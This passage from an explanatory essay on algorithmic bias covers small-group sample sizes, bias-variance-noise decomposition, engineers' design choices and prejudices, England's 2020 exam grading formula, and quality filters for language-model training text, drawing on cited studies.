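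The formula also applies only above a minimum group size, which Rolf and colleagues set at 50 for the online courses, so it would not cover a group of 44. Its estimates are also unreliable. In a test with book reviews, the researchers used a small pilot sample to choose the mix of history and fantasy reviews for a larger one. On average, this lowered the error for the worse-served genre without raising the overall error. But when they planned a sample of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82% across ten pilots.

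### A university with 44 Indigenous students

In *Assessing the Fairness of Graduation Predictions*, Anderson, Boodhwani and Baker tested five models that predicted whether students at a public university in the southern United States would graduate within six years. Of the 14,706 students in the data, 44 were American Indian. The researchers trained the models on 80% of the records and tested them on the rest, so the test included only about ten American Indian students.

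Anderson and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen graduate above a randomly chosen non-graduate. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. All five models scored 0.66 for American Indian students and about 0.80 for white students. This is weaker evidence that the models work poorly for Indigenous students than Baker and Hawn suggest when they cite it. The standard error for American Indian students was 0.18, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.3, which is worse than guessing, to 1. Anderson and colleagues caution against drawing conclusions about such small groups.

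A shortage of records makes a model hard to check as well as hard to train. The researchers worried most about students wrongly predicted to succeed, because advisers might not offer them help. This error was 10 to 12 percentage points more common for American Indian students than for everyone else, but the difference was not statistically significant. For white students the difference was only 3 to 4 points, but it was significant because there were 5,772 of them.

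Training a separate model for each group did not appreciably improve results for any group in the study. With only about 35 American Indian students to learn from, the separate models for that group scored from 0.46 to 0.86, depending on the algorithm. The shared models relied mainly on grades and completed credits, which Anderson and colleagues suggest may be why their patterns held across groups.

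### Proportional samples and large enough samples

The university's data covered full-time students from seven autumn intakes, so American Indian students made up roughly the same share of the data as of the student body, but the sample still included too few of them. Proportional data can also fail in other ways. Models that predict college success have made more mistakes about some groups than others even when trained on nationally representative American data.

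Under the square-root rule, a group needs 400 records to bring its term down to 0.05. If 44 of every 14,706 students are American Indian, a proportional sample would need about 134,000 students to include 400 American Indians, or about nine universities of that size. Baker and Hawn recommend combining data from several universities in such cases, or over-sampling, which means collecting enough records from small groups that their share of the data exceeds their share of the population.

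Over-sampling can even lower the average error for the whole population. This can happen when a group makes up 10% of the population, engineers can collect 1,000 records in total, and the square-root rule holds for both groups.

| Records from the small and large groups | Small group's term | Large group's term | Average over the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 900 (proportional) | 0.100 | 0.033 | 0.040 |
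| 188 and 812 (lowest average) | 0.073 | 0.035 | 0.039 |
| 500 and 500 (equal) | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

Moving 88 records from the large group to the small one improves accuracy a lot for the small group and reduces it very little for the large group. Rolf and colleagues proved more generally that if *p* and *q* are the same for every group, each group's best share of the sample is proportional to (its population share × *σ*²) to the power 1/(*p* + 1). When *σ* is also the same for every group, a group smaller than average should get at least its population share. An equal split gives smaller groups even more than this rule does and raises the average error, so an engineer who chooses it is putting equal accuracy ahead of the lowest average error.

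### Emotion detectors and the limits of pooling

Combining records from different places works best when the same patterns hold in all of them. Ocumpaugh, Baker and colleagues tested this in *Population validity for educational data mining models* (2014) with urban, suburban and rural students in the northeastern United States who used ASSISTments, a mathematics program. They built detectors for four emotional states and found that detectors trained mainly on one group of students did not generalize to the others.

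Detectors trained on all three kinds of student worked more widely than those trained on one, but they still fell short. Detectors carried over better between urban and suburban students than to rural ones. Baker and Hawn cite the same study as an example of aggregation bias, in which pooled detectors did worse than detectors built for each group alone. The two accounts are compatible. A rural school with plenty of its own data would do better with its own detector, but a rural school with no data would do better with a pooled detector than with one trained on urban students.

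*Generalizability of Sensor-Free Affect Detection Models in a Longitudinal Dataset* (Jensen, Hutt and D'Mello, 2019) found less of a problem in a much larger study, which used a year of data from 69,174 students on an online mathematics platform. The students were grouped by demographic features and by how they typically used the platform, and emotion detectors trained on one group worked about as well on the others. Detectors built for a single group had only a small advantage over a general one. In simulations, training sets smaller than 1,500 produced unstable models, which made it hard to tell how well they would work on other groups. The groups differ from Ocumpaugh's, so this result does not overturn the earlier one, but some apparent failures in small studies may be due to chance.

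The 2025 study by Nasiar and colleagues needs the same caution because only 18 students identified themselves as West African. Its confusion detector had an AUC of 0.55 for those students, little better than guessing, and 0.66 for students who reported other backgrounds. The researchers treat such gaps as a reason to test larger samples.

### Face analysis since Gender Shades

The best-known case of representation bias comes from *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classify photographed faces as male or female. The programs made far more errors for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men, a difference that did not show in their overall accuracy. According to Rolf and colleagues, companies responded by collecting more data on the groups for which the study had found errors, and this often raised overall accuracy as well.

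Those results describe products from 2018, so they are a poor guide to the accuracy of face analysis now. There is some later evidence that the problem persists in education. Nasiar and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ashwin and Biswas in which facial emotion detectors misclassified students with darker skin more often.

Collecting more faces raises a problem of consent, since companies can easily gather photographs without asking the people in them. Rolf and colleagues warn that targeted collection can evade consent or put particular groups under extra surveillance. Developers who want to avoid this have had few images to work with. In Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE*, the project's lead researcher, Alice Xiang, says the shortage of ethically sourced public datasets makes even a basic check for bias difficult, and the company reports that some developers have responded by not checking at all.

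Sony AI published a dataset called the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark in November 2025. It contains more than 10,000 images of almost 2,000 people from 81 countries or regions, who received detailed information about the project and its risks before consenting, as Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly* reports. According to Sony AI's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (2025), the company paid the participants and balanced the dataset demographically. Developers can also examine conditions such as camera, lighting and distance, which should help them distinguish a model's poor performance on dark skin from poor performance in dim rooms.

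The dataset is for testing models, so it can reveal a gap but does not supply the training data to close it. It includes two thousand people from 81 places, an average of about 25 per place, which is enough to compare broad groups but too few to judge a model's accuracy in most individual countries.

### Separating bias, variance and noise

A shortage of examples is only one possible reason a model makes more errors for one group. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) shows how to divide each group's error into three parts. One part is called bias, a technical term with a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in the debate.

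| Part of the error | Meaning | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | The type of model is too simple to fit the group's pattern, however many examples it has | A more flexible model |
| Variance | The predictions depend on which people happened to be in the training data | More examples |
| Noise | The features do not contain enough information to predict the outcome | More informative features |

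A model that fits a straight line to attendance and grades will have high bias for a group in which the relationship is curved. Noise will be high for students who care for relatives if attendance predicts dropping out poorly for them but well for most students, and the school keeps no record of caring duties.

The gap between groups A and B is then the size of this sum:

(noise for A − noise for B) + (bias for A − bias for B) + (variance for A − variance for B)

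The sources of a gap in error rates can offset each other. Suppose that noise adds 6 points more to men's error than to women's, while a shortage of women's records adds 4 points of variance to women's error. Men's error is then 2 points higher. Collecting more women's records could remove the 4 points and widen the gap to 6, although the model would be more accurate for women and no less accurate for men. An engineer who looked only at the gap might conclude that the new data had done harm.

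Chen and colleagues also proved that if noise differs between groups, even the best possible model for the available features will have unequal errors. An engineer can then equalise them only by finding more information or by accepting worse predictions than the features allow.

They tried the method on American census data, with a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. It missed 45% of the women who did and 39% of the men. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap in this kind of error by 40%, and the researchers estimated that unlimited data would bring it down to about 4 points. The model also wrongly placed 11% of lower-earning men above $50,000, but only 3% of lower-earning women. That gap would stay at about 8 points even with unlimited data.

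The researchers looked for groups in which the model's error rates differed most between women and men, to find out where better features might help. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. In other jobs the figures were much closer, at 54% and 46%. The recorded features may have explained pay better for male managers than for female managers. If so, dividing managers into finer categories could reduce the gap.

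A group's share of the training data can be a poor guide to how accurate a model will be for that group. Chen and colleagues used the notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients to predict who would die in hospital. The error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up only 3.4% of the data, even though white patients made up 71%.

### When more data from a group does not help

More examples mainly reduce variance, so they do little for a group whose errors come from noise, an ill-suited model or biased labels.

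Records from a particular group may also be unnecessary if the model can learn what it needs from other people's records. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) studied fine-tuning, in which engineers take a model already trained on one set of data and train it further on another. They kept the size of the second set fixed and varied one group's share of it from 0% to 100%. A model that read chest X-rays did equally well on older patients whether their images made up all of the second set or none of it. A model that examined skin lesions was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the second set contained no images from that source.

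How much a group benefited from extra data depended on how the original model represented the groups. A model turns each image or text into a list of numbers before making its prediction. If two groups' lists are similar for people with the same outcome, what the model learns from one group carries over to the other, but if the lists are very different, each group needs its own examples. The benefit had no consistent relationship with how rare the group had been in the original data, how badly the original model had done on it, or how unevenly its outcomes were distributed.

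Alloula and colleagues proved a version of this for the case where engineers retrain only the model's last layer, and they found supporting correlations in their experiments. Their evidence that the separation causes the difference is still preliminary. The result also doesn't justify leaving a group out altogether, because the original models' training data, randomly sampled from the same datasets, probably already included members of every group.

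Extra data can make predictions worse if it comes from a different population. Rolf and colleagues used images from several studies to train a model to recognise skin cancer. One study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 images, and every lesion in it was benign. When the researchers left that study out of the training data, the model's AUC on images from the other studies rose from 0.890 to 0.905.

An engineer can often find out whether more data would help before paying for it. Chen and colleagues trained models on increasingly large portions of the data they already had and plotted each group's error. If a group's error is still falling at the full size, more records of the same kind will probably reduce it further. If the error has levelled off, the money is better spent on new features or a different model. For a group of 44, the plot would be too erratic to read, so the engineer would have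 to collect more records to find out whether more data would help.

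## The engineers' decisions and how far their own views matter

After collecting data, engineers still have to choose which columns the model may use, which errors are most important to avoid, and which of several finished models to keep. These choices can change who is harmed by the model's mistakes, even if the data stays the same.

### Race and gender as features

A survey by Paquette and colleagues showed that education researchers often use demographic data to make predictions but not to test their models. *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables*, an article in the Journal of Educational Data Mining, argues that researchers should use the data for testing instead of prediction.

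The article considers two arguments for including demographic features: that they make predictions more accurate, and that leaving them out amounts to colour-blind racism, which ignores race and so also ignores the unequal conditions that come with it. The accuracy argument is strongest when the same record means different things in different groups. Suppose a week's absence usually signals trouble, but students of one faith miss a week every year for a religious holiday. A model without information about faith will overstate their risk. Engineers could often do better by recording the reason for each absence, which would also help a student who missed a week for a funeral.

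The article argues against using demographic features as model inputs because they make predictions harder to act on. An adviser can help a student improve her attendance but can't change her ethnicity. Demographic features may also reinforce bias, and they depend on crude categories of people. The article concludes that demographic data does more for fairness when engineers use it to test a model than when they use it as an input, although the right choice can vary with the context.

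Part of that context is how the college uses the score. If students from poor families drop out more often, a model that includes family income will give them higher risk scores. Those scores would get these students more tutoring, but fewer places if the college used the scores for admissions.

Removing group membership as a feature may change less than engineers expect, because other features can reveal it. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 10% of group A and 30% of group B drop out. Most members of each group live in that group's own district, and the district itself has no effect on dropping out.

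| What the model can use | Average predicted risk, group A | Average predicted risk, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group itself | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| District, which matches the group for 90% of students | 13.6% | 26.4% | 12.8 points |
| District, which matches the group for 70% of students | 18.4% | 21.6% | 3.2 points |
| Nothing that distinguishes the groups | 20% | 20% | 0 |

If *p* is the share of students whose district matches their group, the gap shrinks to (2*p* − 1)² of its original size. With a 90% match, almost two thirds of the gap remains. The model also now overestimates the risk for a student from group A who lives in group B's district, predicting 28% when the true figure is 10%.

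Real data usually contains many partial proxies, which together can reveal more than any one of them, as they did in the admissions files that Isley and colleagues studied. An engineer who deletes race from the whole database can no longer check whether proxies have taken its place, so it is safer to keep the column for testing even if the model never uses it.

### Which errors to minimise, and which model to keep

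A training procedure needs a goal, and a common one is the highest average accuracy. In the philosophical study *Fuck the Algorithm*, Stinson (2022) argues that researchers often take this goal for granted although it is a choice. It works well when most people in the data cluster around one typical case, but much less well for people far from that case, who often include members of minorities.

Stinson's simplest example is k-means, a standard procedure that sorts data into a chosen number of clusters and places a centre in each. Ghadiri and colleagues showed that k-means can put both centres inside a large, spread-out group and none in a small, distant one. They then changed the procedure's goal so that each group got a centre.

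Something similar could happen at a college that can afford two versions of an introductory maths course. Suppose it sets their levels from an entry test on which 50 students scored 70, 50 scored 60, and five newcomers from a different school system scored 50. K-means would choose the levels that minimise the total squared distance between each student's score and the nearer level. Another rule would average the squared distances separately for the newcomers and for everyone else, and choose the levels that minimise the larger average.

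| Rule | Course levels | Distance for the five newcomers | Distance for the students who scored 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise the total | 70 and 59.1 | 9.1 | 0.9 |
| Protect the worse-served group | 70 and 54.1 | 4.1 | 5.9 |

The scores are accurate and nobody is missing from the data, so the difference comes entirely from the goal. The second rule isn't obviously better, because it brings the course five points closer to five students but moves it five points further from fifty others. Somebody has to decide whether that is worthwhile, and an engineer who runs the standard procedure has decided, perhaps without noticing.

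Engineers also usually train several models and keep the most accurate. If two are equally accurate, they have to choose on other grounds, such as speed or habit. Suppose two models that predict which students will drop out each make 130 mistakes about 1,000 students, 100 of whom come from rural schools. The first is wrong about 30 rural students and 100 others, and the second about 13 rural students and 117 others. Both are 87% accurate, but the error rate for rural students is 30% with the first and 13% with the second. An engineer who looks only at overall accuracy has no reason to prefer the second.

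Comparing tied models group by group takes little work, but it won't always turn up a better one. The five graduation models that Anderson and colleagues tested did equally well for American Indian students, so switching between them would not have measurably helped those students. The test included so few of them that a model could have seemed better just by chance. An engineer who picks a model for its results on a small group should test it again on students whose data wasn't used to choose it.

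### England's 2020 exam grades

Designers' assumptions can produce unequal results without any machine learning. In 2020, officials cancelled A-levels, the school-leaving exams on which English university places depend, because of the pandemic. Teachers graded every student instead, but their grades are usually slightly higher than exam results, so officials used a formula to bring them into line with those of earlier years.

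As Stinson describes it, the formula tied students' grades closely to their school's past results. If nobody at a school had ever earned an A*, the top grade, nobody there could get one in 2020. If a tenth of a school's students had failed before, the bottom tenth would fail again, regardless of their own work.

Suppose such a school entered 20 students for physics. The formula would fail two of them, even if the teaching had improved and all 20 would have passed the exam. At another school, where results had got worse, it would pass students who would have failed. These mistakes can cancel out, so a formula could award the right number of each grade nationally and still give many students the wrong one.

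On average, students at fee-paying schools got higher grades, and students at state schools in poor neighbourhoods got lower ones. Some fell from an A* to a C and lost places at elite universities, and days of protest followed.

Stinson blames the decision to force each student's grade to fit the school's record in such detail, not the data. The data covered every school, and exam results are arguably less biased than teachers' grades. Stinson also thinks it reasonable to correct for a school whose teachers habitually grade too high. The argument is mostly persuasive, but accurate records of unequal schools still contain historical bias, and any formula that relies on them will carry some of it forward. Students lost places because of the records only because the designers assumed that each school's new students would perform like its old ones.

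### Testing whether engineers' prejudices cause the bias

The designers of the formula need not have had anything against poor students. Stinson thinks they probably failed to consider that a talented student might attend a school with weak results. That would be a blind spot, which a whole team can share if its members have similar backgrounds. People who call engineers biased may mean a blind spot like this, or they may mean prejudice, a lower opinion of some group that affects an engineer's work. They may also mean conditions set by an employer, such as a deadline that leaves no time to test the system on each group, which hiring less prejudiced engineers would not change.

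Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, compared the effects of the data with those of the engineers in a randomised experiment. About 400 engineers each wrote a program to predict people's maths scores from the biographical details on a job application. They then applied it to 20,000 people who were not in their training data, producing 8.2 million predictions in total. The scores came from a standardised OECD test given to samples of adults, so the researchers had a true score for everyone, rather than only for people an employer had already selected.

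For *Biased Programmers?* (2019), Cowgill and Dell'Acqua ran a trial in which they gave some engineers a representative sample of test-takers and others a skewed one. The trial's public registration describes the skewed sample as a "dataset of convenience" made up of people who fit the stereotype about who is good at maths.

A sample like that can mislead even if every record in it is correct. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a test, and in each group half score 300 and half score 200. Both groups average 250. If the sample leaves out half of the high-scoring women and half of the low-scoring men, the remaining men average 267 and the remaining women 233. A model trained on this sample will predict lower scores for women, although the two groups did equally well.

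The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four groups.

| Training data | Extra help | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed | None | The comparison group |
| Representative | None | Less bias, and engineers worked longer |
| Skewed | A reminder that algorithms can be biased | More accurate predictions, but mainly through less variance |
| Skewed | The reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on correcting skewed samples | Less bias among engineers who understood the paper, but most did not follow it |

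They also varied the rewards within each group. For students on a course, the registration describes two pass marks for accuracy and two levels of extra credit. Freelancers were to compete for prizes and bonuses.

Cowgill and colleagues measured bias partly by comparing predictions with true scores, and partly through an audit that gave each program pairs of candidates identical except for gender. If a program predicted 260 for the man and 245 for the woman, the 15-point gap was due to gender alone. A program that ignores gender will always pass this audit, even if it marks women down through proxies such as their occupation. Comparing predictions with true scores can expose that kind of bias.

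The researchers concluded that biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. But a third of the benefit of better data came through the engineers. Those with representative data spent more hours on their programs, and the rewards had more effect on them. According to the researchers, they worked longer because an extra hour achieves more when the data is good. A company that pays for better data may therefore also get more careful engineering.

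The reminder made predictions more accurate, mostly by reducing scattered errors, but it reduced the systematic error much less. The technical paper helped engineers who understood it, but they may have been more skilled to begin with, so their results don't show what it would do for everyone. Most engineers given the paper did not follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua had noted in the registration that programmers might misunderstand the techniques, ignore them or apply them wrongly.

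Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or engineers with low implicit bias wrote less biased programs. They measured implicit bias with a psychological test of how strongly people associate gender with careers. If prejudice of this kind were a major cause of biased predictions, engineers who scored low on the test should have produced fairer ones.

### What the experiment leaves open

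The comparison between types of engineer is weaker evidence than the comparison between datasets, because the researchers could assign data at random but not gender, race or attitudes. Only about 5% of the engineers, or roughly 20 people, were Black or Latino, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between them and the others. Engineers can also avoid prejudice more easily on a task with a clear right answer, such as predicting a test score, than on one that calls for judgement, such as defining a "promising" student.

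Most of the engineers were attending a machine-learning bootcamp at a large research university, where the task was graded homework. They had only 1.2 years of work experience on average, though nearly a third had been software engineers at a well-known company. The researchers added 60 freelancers with an average of 3.9 years' experience, well short of the 200 they had planned in their registration.

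More importantly, the researchers had already made many of the decisions that engineers or their employers normally make. They chose maths scores as the label, supplied the features and rewarded accuracy on a representative population. Few employers test their models on such a population, and a company that tests on data with the same skew as the training data will reward engineers for reproducing the skew. The experiment therefore compares the effect of the data with the effect of the choices left to engineers after someone else has set the task sensibly.

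The finding that data was the main cause also depends on how badly the researchers skewed it. If they had left out only a few high-scoring women, the data would have contributed less, and the engineers' choices would have accounted for a larger share of the remaining bias. The result therefore doesn't give a fixed ratio that applies to hiring or college admissions.

### Why a mixed team can help when its members are no fairer

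Cowgill and colleagues found that engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar mistakes, and this was clearest for gender. Two men's errors were more likely to be correlated than a man's and a woman's, so averaging the two men's predictions removed less error.

The arithmetic shows what such averaging can and can't do. Suppose that two engineers' predictions share a systematic error *b*, which comes from their data. Each engineer's other errors have a typical size of *s*, and the correlation between the two engineers' errors is *r*. The average squared error of their combined prediction is then

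*b*² + *s*²(1 + *r*)/2

Take *b* as 5 points and *s* as 10, figures chosen only for illustration.

| Who makes the prediction | Typical total error |
|---|---|
| One engineer | 11.2 |
| Two engineers whose errors are highly correlated (*r* = 0.8) | 10.7 |
| Two engineers whose errors are less correlated (*r* = 0.4) | 9.7 |

Choosing a partner who makes different mistakes improves the result, even though neither partner is more accurate or less biased than anyone else. But *b* stays at 5 in every row. If both engineers learn from a file that is missing its best female mathematicians, averaging their work won't correct the omission.

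This is the best measured evidence that engineers with similar backgrounds share blind spots, though it doesn't establish why. Men may have made similar mistakes because they saw the problem the same way, or because they had learned the same techniques. The gain came from averaging the engineers' separate programs after they had finished. Real teams usually argue over a single program, and someone with a different background might notice that a label is unfair or that a group is missing. Nobody in the experiment had the chance to do that, so the result may understate the value of a diverse team. The experiment also excluded the ways real teams fail, such as a manager overruling the person who noticed the problem.

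### Why engineers may miss errors that confirm what they expect

An unprejudiced engineer can still let a biased result through by failing to question it. In *There must be an error here!*, Ferman and Finamor (2025) tested whether people check their code less carefully when it gives the answer they expected. They built their experiment into a data exercise given to 1,036 applicants for research posts and fellowships at the World Bank.

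The applicants first read about six real trials in which teaching matched to pupils' level had raised test scores. More than 87% predicted that a similar, invented programme would have an effect of about the same size. The applicants then analysed data from two states, one after the other. The accompanying guide explained that 99 stood for a missing test score in both files. Applicants who overlooked this and treated 99 as a real score found that the programme had helped pupils in one state and harmed them in the other. The true effect was about zero in both. Ferman and Finamor randomised which false result came first.

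Among 788 applicants who had shown that they could run the analysis, 7.8% caught the mistake at once when it made the programme look helpful, and 8.8% when it made the programme look harmful. The researchers had planned to test this difference, but it was too small to distinguish from chance. They later added a comparison of who caught the mistake only in the second state. Combining the two comparisons, they estimated that a surprising result raised detection by 1.4 percentage points, or nearly a fifth (*p* = 0.05). There was no sign that better-trained applicants were less prone to this.

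The experiment did not study discrimination, so applying its result to biased models is an inference. Suppose students who changed schools have the same average score as other students, 60, but half of their scores are missing, compared with a tenth of everyone else's. If the database records a missing score as zero, students who moved will appear to average 30 and the rest 54. An engineer who expects such students to struggle might accept those figures, but would be more likely to look for an error if the students who moved appeared to score far higher than everyone else.

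Ferman and Finamor suspect that researchers overlook mistakes in placebo tests, where they expect and hope to find no effect. The same could happen when a company tests its model for fairness. An engineer who hopes to find no gap between groups has a similar reason to stop checking once the test shows none.

Over 90% of applicants missed the mistake at first, whichever result they saw, which may be more striking than the small difference their expectations made. This high failure rate is a reason to have a second person check the code, whatever the first person believes. Ferman and Finamor suggest that code review before publication could also lead researchers to check their own work more thoroughly.

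### What practitioners say

In a survey of 61 AI practitioners, Malik, Bano and Zowghi (2025), in *Diversity and Inclusion in AI*, found that 67% thought diverse and inclusive teams reduce bias, while 10% thought they had little or no effect. For diverse data, 87% thought it reduces bias. The researchers recruited respondents through professional networks and social media, which may have attracted people already interested in the subject.

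These answers are opinions about causes, so they can't confirm or refute the measurements by Cowgill and colleagues, who also compared individuals rather than teams. Practitioners are more reliable sources on what happens at work. Only 41% of the respondents said that their organisations audit datasets for bias. While 59% said that their organisations consider diversity and inclusion before and during development, 41% said that they do so afterwards.

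Interviews suggest that employers' priorities are one reason. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners and found that projects often ranked fairness below performance, deadlines and missing features. Some practitioners had no clear definition of fairness to work towards. Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine practitioners for a doctoral dissertation, *Beyond the Algorithm*. They also described pressure to put speed and efficiency first, as well as historical inequality and design assumptions that exclude people.

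*Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (De Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola, 2026) examines four projects at a software company based in Brazil, where 25 staff described warning signs of bias. One person described giving a model only pictures of people against a plain background that contrasted with their skin and clothes. That made the task easier, but the system failed in a busy shopping centre. The same person warned that a model can reach 90% accuracy while getting every member of one class wrong. Both problems can arise without any prejudice among the engineers, when a team takes the quickest route to a good overall score.

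The staff also named homogeneous teams as a warning sign, and one said that diverse teams are less likely to introduce bias. But the researchers did not compare models built by diverse and homogeneous teams, so the study does not show whether team diversity reduces bias.

Engineers' attitudes seem to affect what they say they would do. In *'It wasn't me'*, Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024) randomly assigned 263 American programmers to read either that people are responsible for how technology develops or that technology is beyond their control. Those who read that people are responsible expressed a stronger intention to correct bias in AI. The difference appeared mainly among programmers who favoured hierarchy between social groups, because those who favoured equality intended to correct bias whichever account they read.

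Engineers who intend to build a fairer model may not succeed. In the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, engineers received a warning about bias, technical advice and a reward for accuracy, but most still did not carry out the correction. Some may not have cared, but those who understood the advice did reduce bias, which suggests that a lack of skill was at least part of the obstacle.

### Is bias "a data problem"?

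Researchers have argued publicly over whether the data is to blame. In June 2020 an image circulated on Twitter showing that a program for sharpening blurred photographs had turned a blurred but recognisable picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man with blue eyes. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". The program had learned from pictures of mainly white people, and LeCun said that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, disagreed, and the dispute became acrimonious.

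Researchers can test LeCun's claim by keeping the system the same and changing the data. When Isley and colleagues altered admissions scores, the models' bias closely tracked the changes. Cowgill and colleagues randomised the data and found that the data mattered most. The claim also suggests a practical remedy, which is to fix the data. In 2019 LeCun shared an article arguing that biased data is easier to fix than biased people, and the disappointing results of reminders and technical advice give that view some support.

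Hooker replied in a 2021 article, which Stinson quotes, that engineers' modelling choices "express a preference for final model behavior". On this view, most people in machine learning already accept that a model's design affects its accuracy on test data, and algorithmic bias is partly the same effect measured separately for each group. Even the Senegal example gives the critics some support, because with either dataset the program would give a minority the features of the majority. Better-balanced data might reduce that tendency, but so might designing the program to offer several possible faces or decline to guess.

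Stinson thinks the two sides often mean different things by "algorithm". Calling an algorithm biased makes no sense if the word means pure mathematics, but a whole system of automated decisions, such as a police force's use of face recognition, can obviously be biased. Stinson uses the word for something in between, a set of rules for performing a particular task. In this sense, the same rules can be fair for one task and unfair for another.

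Even sorting people alphabetically can put an ethnic group at a disadvantage. In 2020 school boards in the Toronto area used alphabetical order to assign children to online classes, but they were slow to hire enough teachers. Classes at the end of the alphabet started two weeks later than the others, and most of the children whose names began with Z were Chinese-Canadian. Stinson found that in American census data, 6.8% of Asian and Pacific Islander people had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people. The boards' list of names was complete and correct, so they could not have solved the problem by fixing the data, but they could have drawn lots instead.

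Stinson separates where a bias is located from who is responsible for it. This answers a possible defence of LeCun's view, that the fault lay in how the boards used the alphabet and not in the alphabet itself. The bias in Toronto was in the rule for sorting children. Whether the boards were negligent depends on whether they should have foreseen the delay and its effects, which Stinson considers a grey area. Similarly, a skewed dataset isn't enough to show that the people who collected it were careless, and an engineer's good intentions don't show that the model is fair.

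When data and design produce a bias together, it may be impossible to say what share comes from the data. In the example of the two maths courses, the standard rule set the lower course nine points above the five newcomers' level. With 100 newcomers, the same rule would have set the courses at 65 and 50, and the lower one would have suited the newcomers exactly. With only five, a different rule would have halved the problem. The college can't gain more newcomers by collecting more data, but it can change the rule.

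## Language models: choosing text, collecting ratings and grading students

Language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict the next word in trillions of words of text, mostly from the web. Developers then train them further on people's ratings of their answers. Web pages rarely state the author's race, class or first language, but the way people write often reveals them. Deciding which writing is good can therefore favour some groups over others.

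| Stage | Fault in the data | Engineers' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering web text | Some regions and groups publish much less than others | Which sources and languages to collect |
| Filtering for quality | The examples of good text come from a narrow range of writers | Which examples to use and how strict to be |
| Training on ratings | Raters may differ from users and mark down unfamiliar English | Whom to recruit and what to ask them |

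### Gathering and filtering web text

Most developers start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) sorted FineWeb, a large collection drawn from that archive, by region and cultural topic. Every combination of region and topic it checked had some text, but the amounts differed more than a hundredfold between regions. Filtering can widen this gap, and it can't add text that people never put online.

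Developers have good reasons to filter web text because, as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the open web is full of repetition, abuse and personal information. For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI trained a filter to distinguish ordinary web pages from Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had recommended. The more a page resembled those sources, the more likely it was to enter the training data.

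To find out whose writing the filter favoured, Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt it from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from American high-school newspapers (*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, 2022). They matched 968 of the schools to official statistics and found that newspapers from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas got higher scores.

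Each factor had a small effect on its own. With the others held constant, a school in a wholly urban county scored 6.9 points out of 100 higher than one in a wholly rural county. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of adults with degrees added 0.6 points, and each doubling of house prices added 1 point. These effects add up. If 60% of adults near the urban school have degrees, compared with 20% near the rural one, and homes near the urban school cost four times as much, the predicted gap is 11.3 points (6.9 + 2.4 + 2.0). But the factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

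The subject of an article mattered more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. Gururangan and colleagues also ran the filter on 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. Its scores barely correlated with the examiners' marks (0.12), but essays about advertising scored about 69 points higher than essays about travelling in a group. The filter also didn't distinguish factually reliable news sites from unreliable ones. A high "quality" score mostly meant that a text resembled the ones OpenAI had chosen as examples.

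Other filters of that period were biased in similar ways. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, ran ten of them on pages from 10.3 million websites, using each site's "about" page to find out who ran it and where. One set of simple rules removed 42% of jewellery designers' pages but only 16% of counsellors'. It also removed 31% of pages from eastern Asia and 26% from northern Europe. Some filters meant to keep only English also removed English pages from countries where English isn't the main language, because they treated each page as being in a single language.

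### What newer filters prefer

Developers have since changed their definition of good text. The makers of FineWeb-Edu had Llama 3, a language model from Meta, score web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a smaller model to imitate those scores. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), choosing a minimum score of 3 keeps 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments, while choosing 2 keeps 5.4 trillion. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes another widely used filter, DCLM, which takes its examples of good text from AI-written instructions and from popular answers on a Reddit forum for simple explanations.

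The educational filters still reward a particular style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) told a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. Average scores rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6 on the three filters they tested. Depending on the filter, 5 to 7% of the pages went from a score of 2 or less to 3 or more. Part of the problem was the labels, which came from a language model. Students who scored 100 pages by the same instructions gave 0.77 points less on average than that model had, though the researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting.

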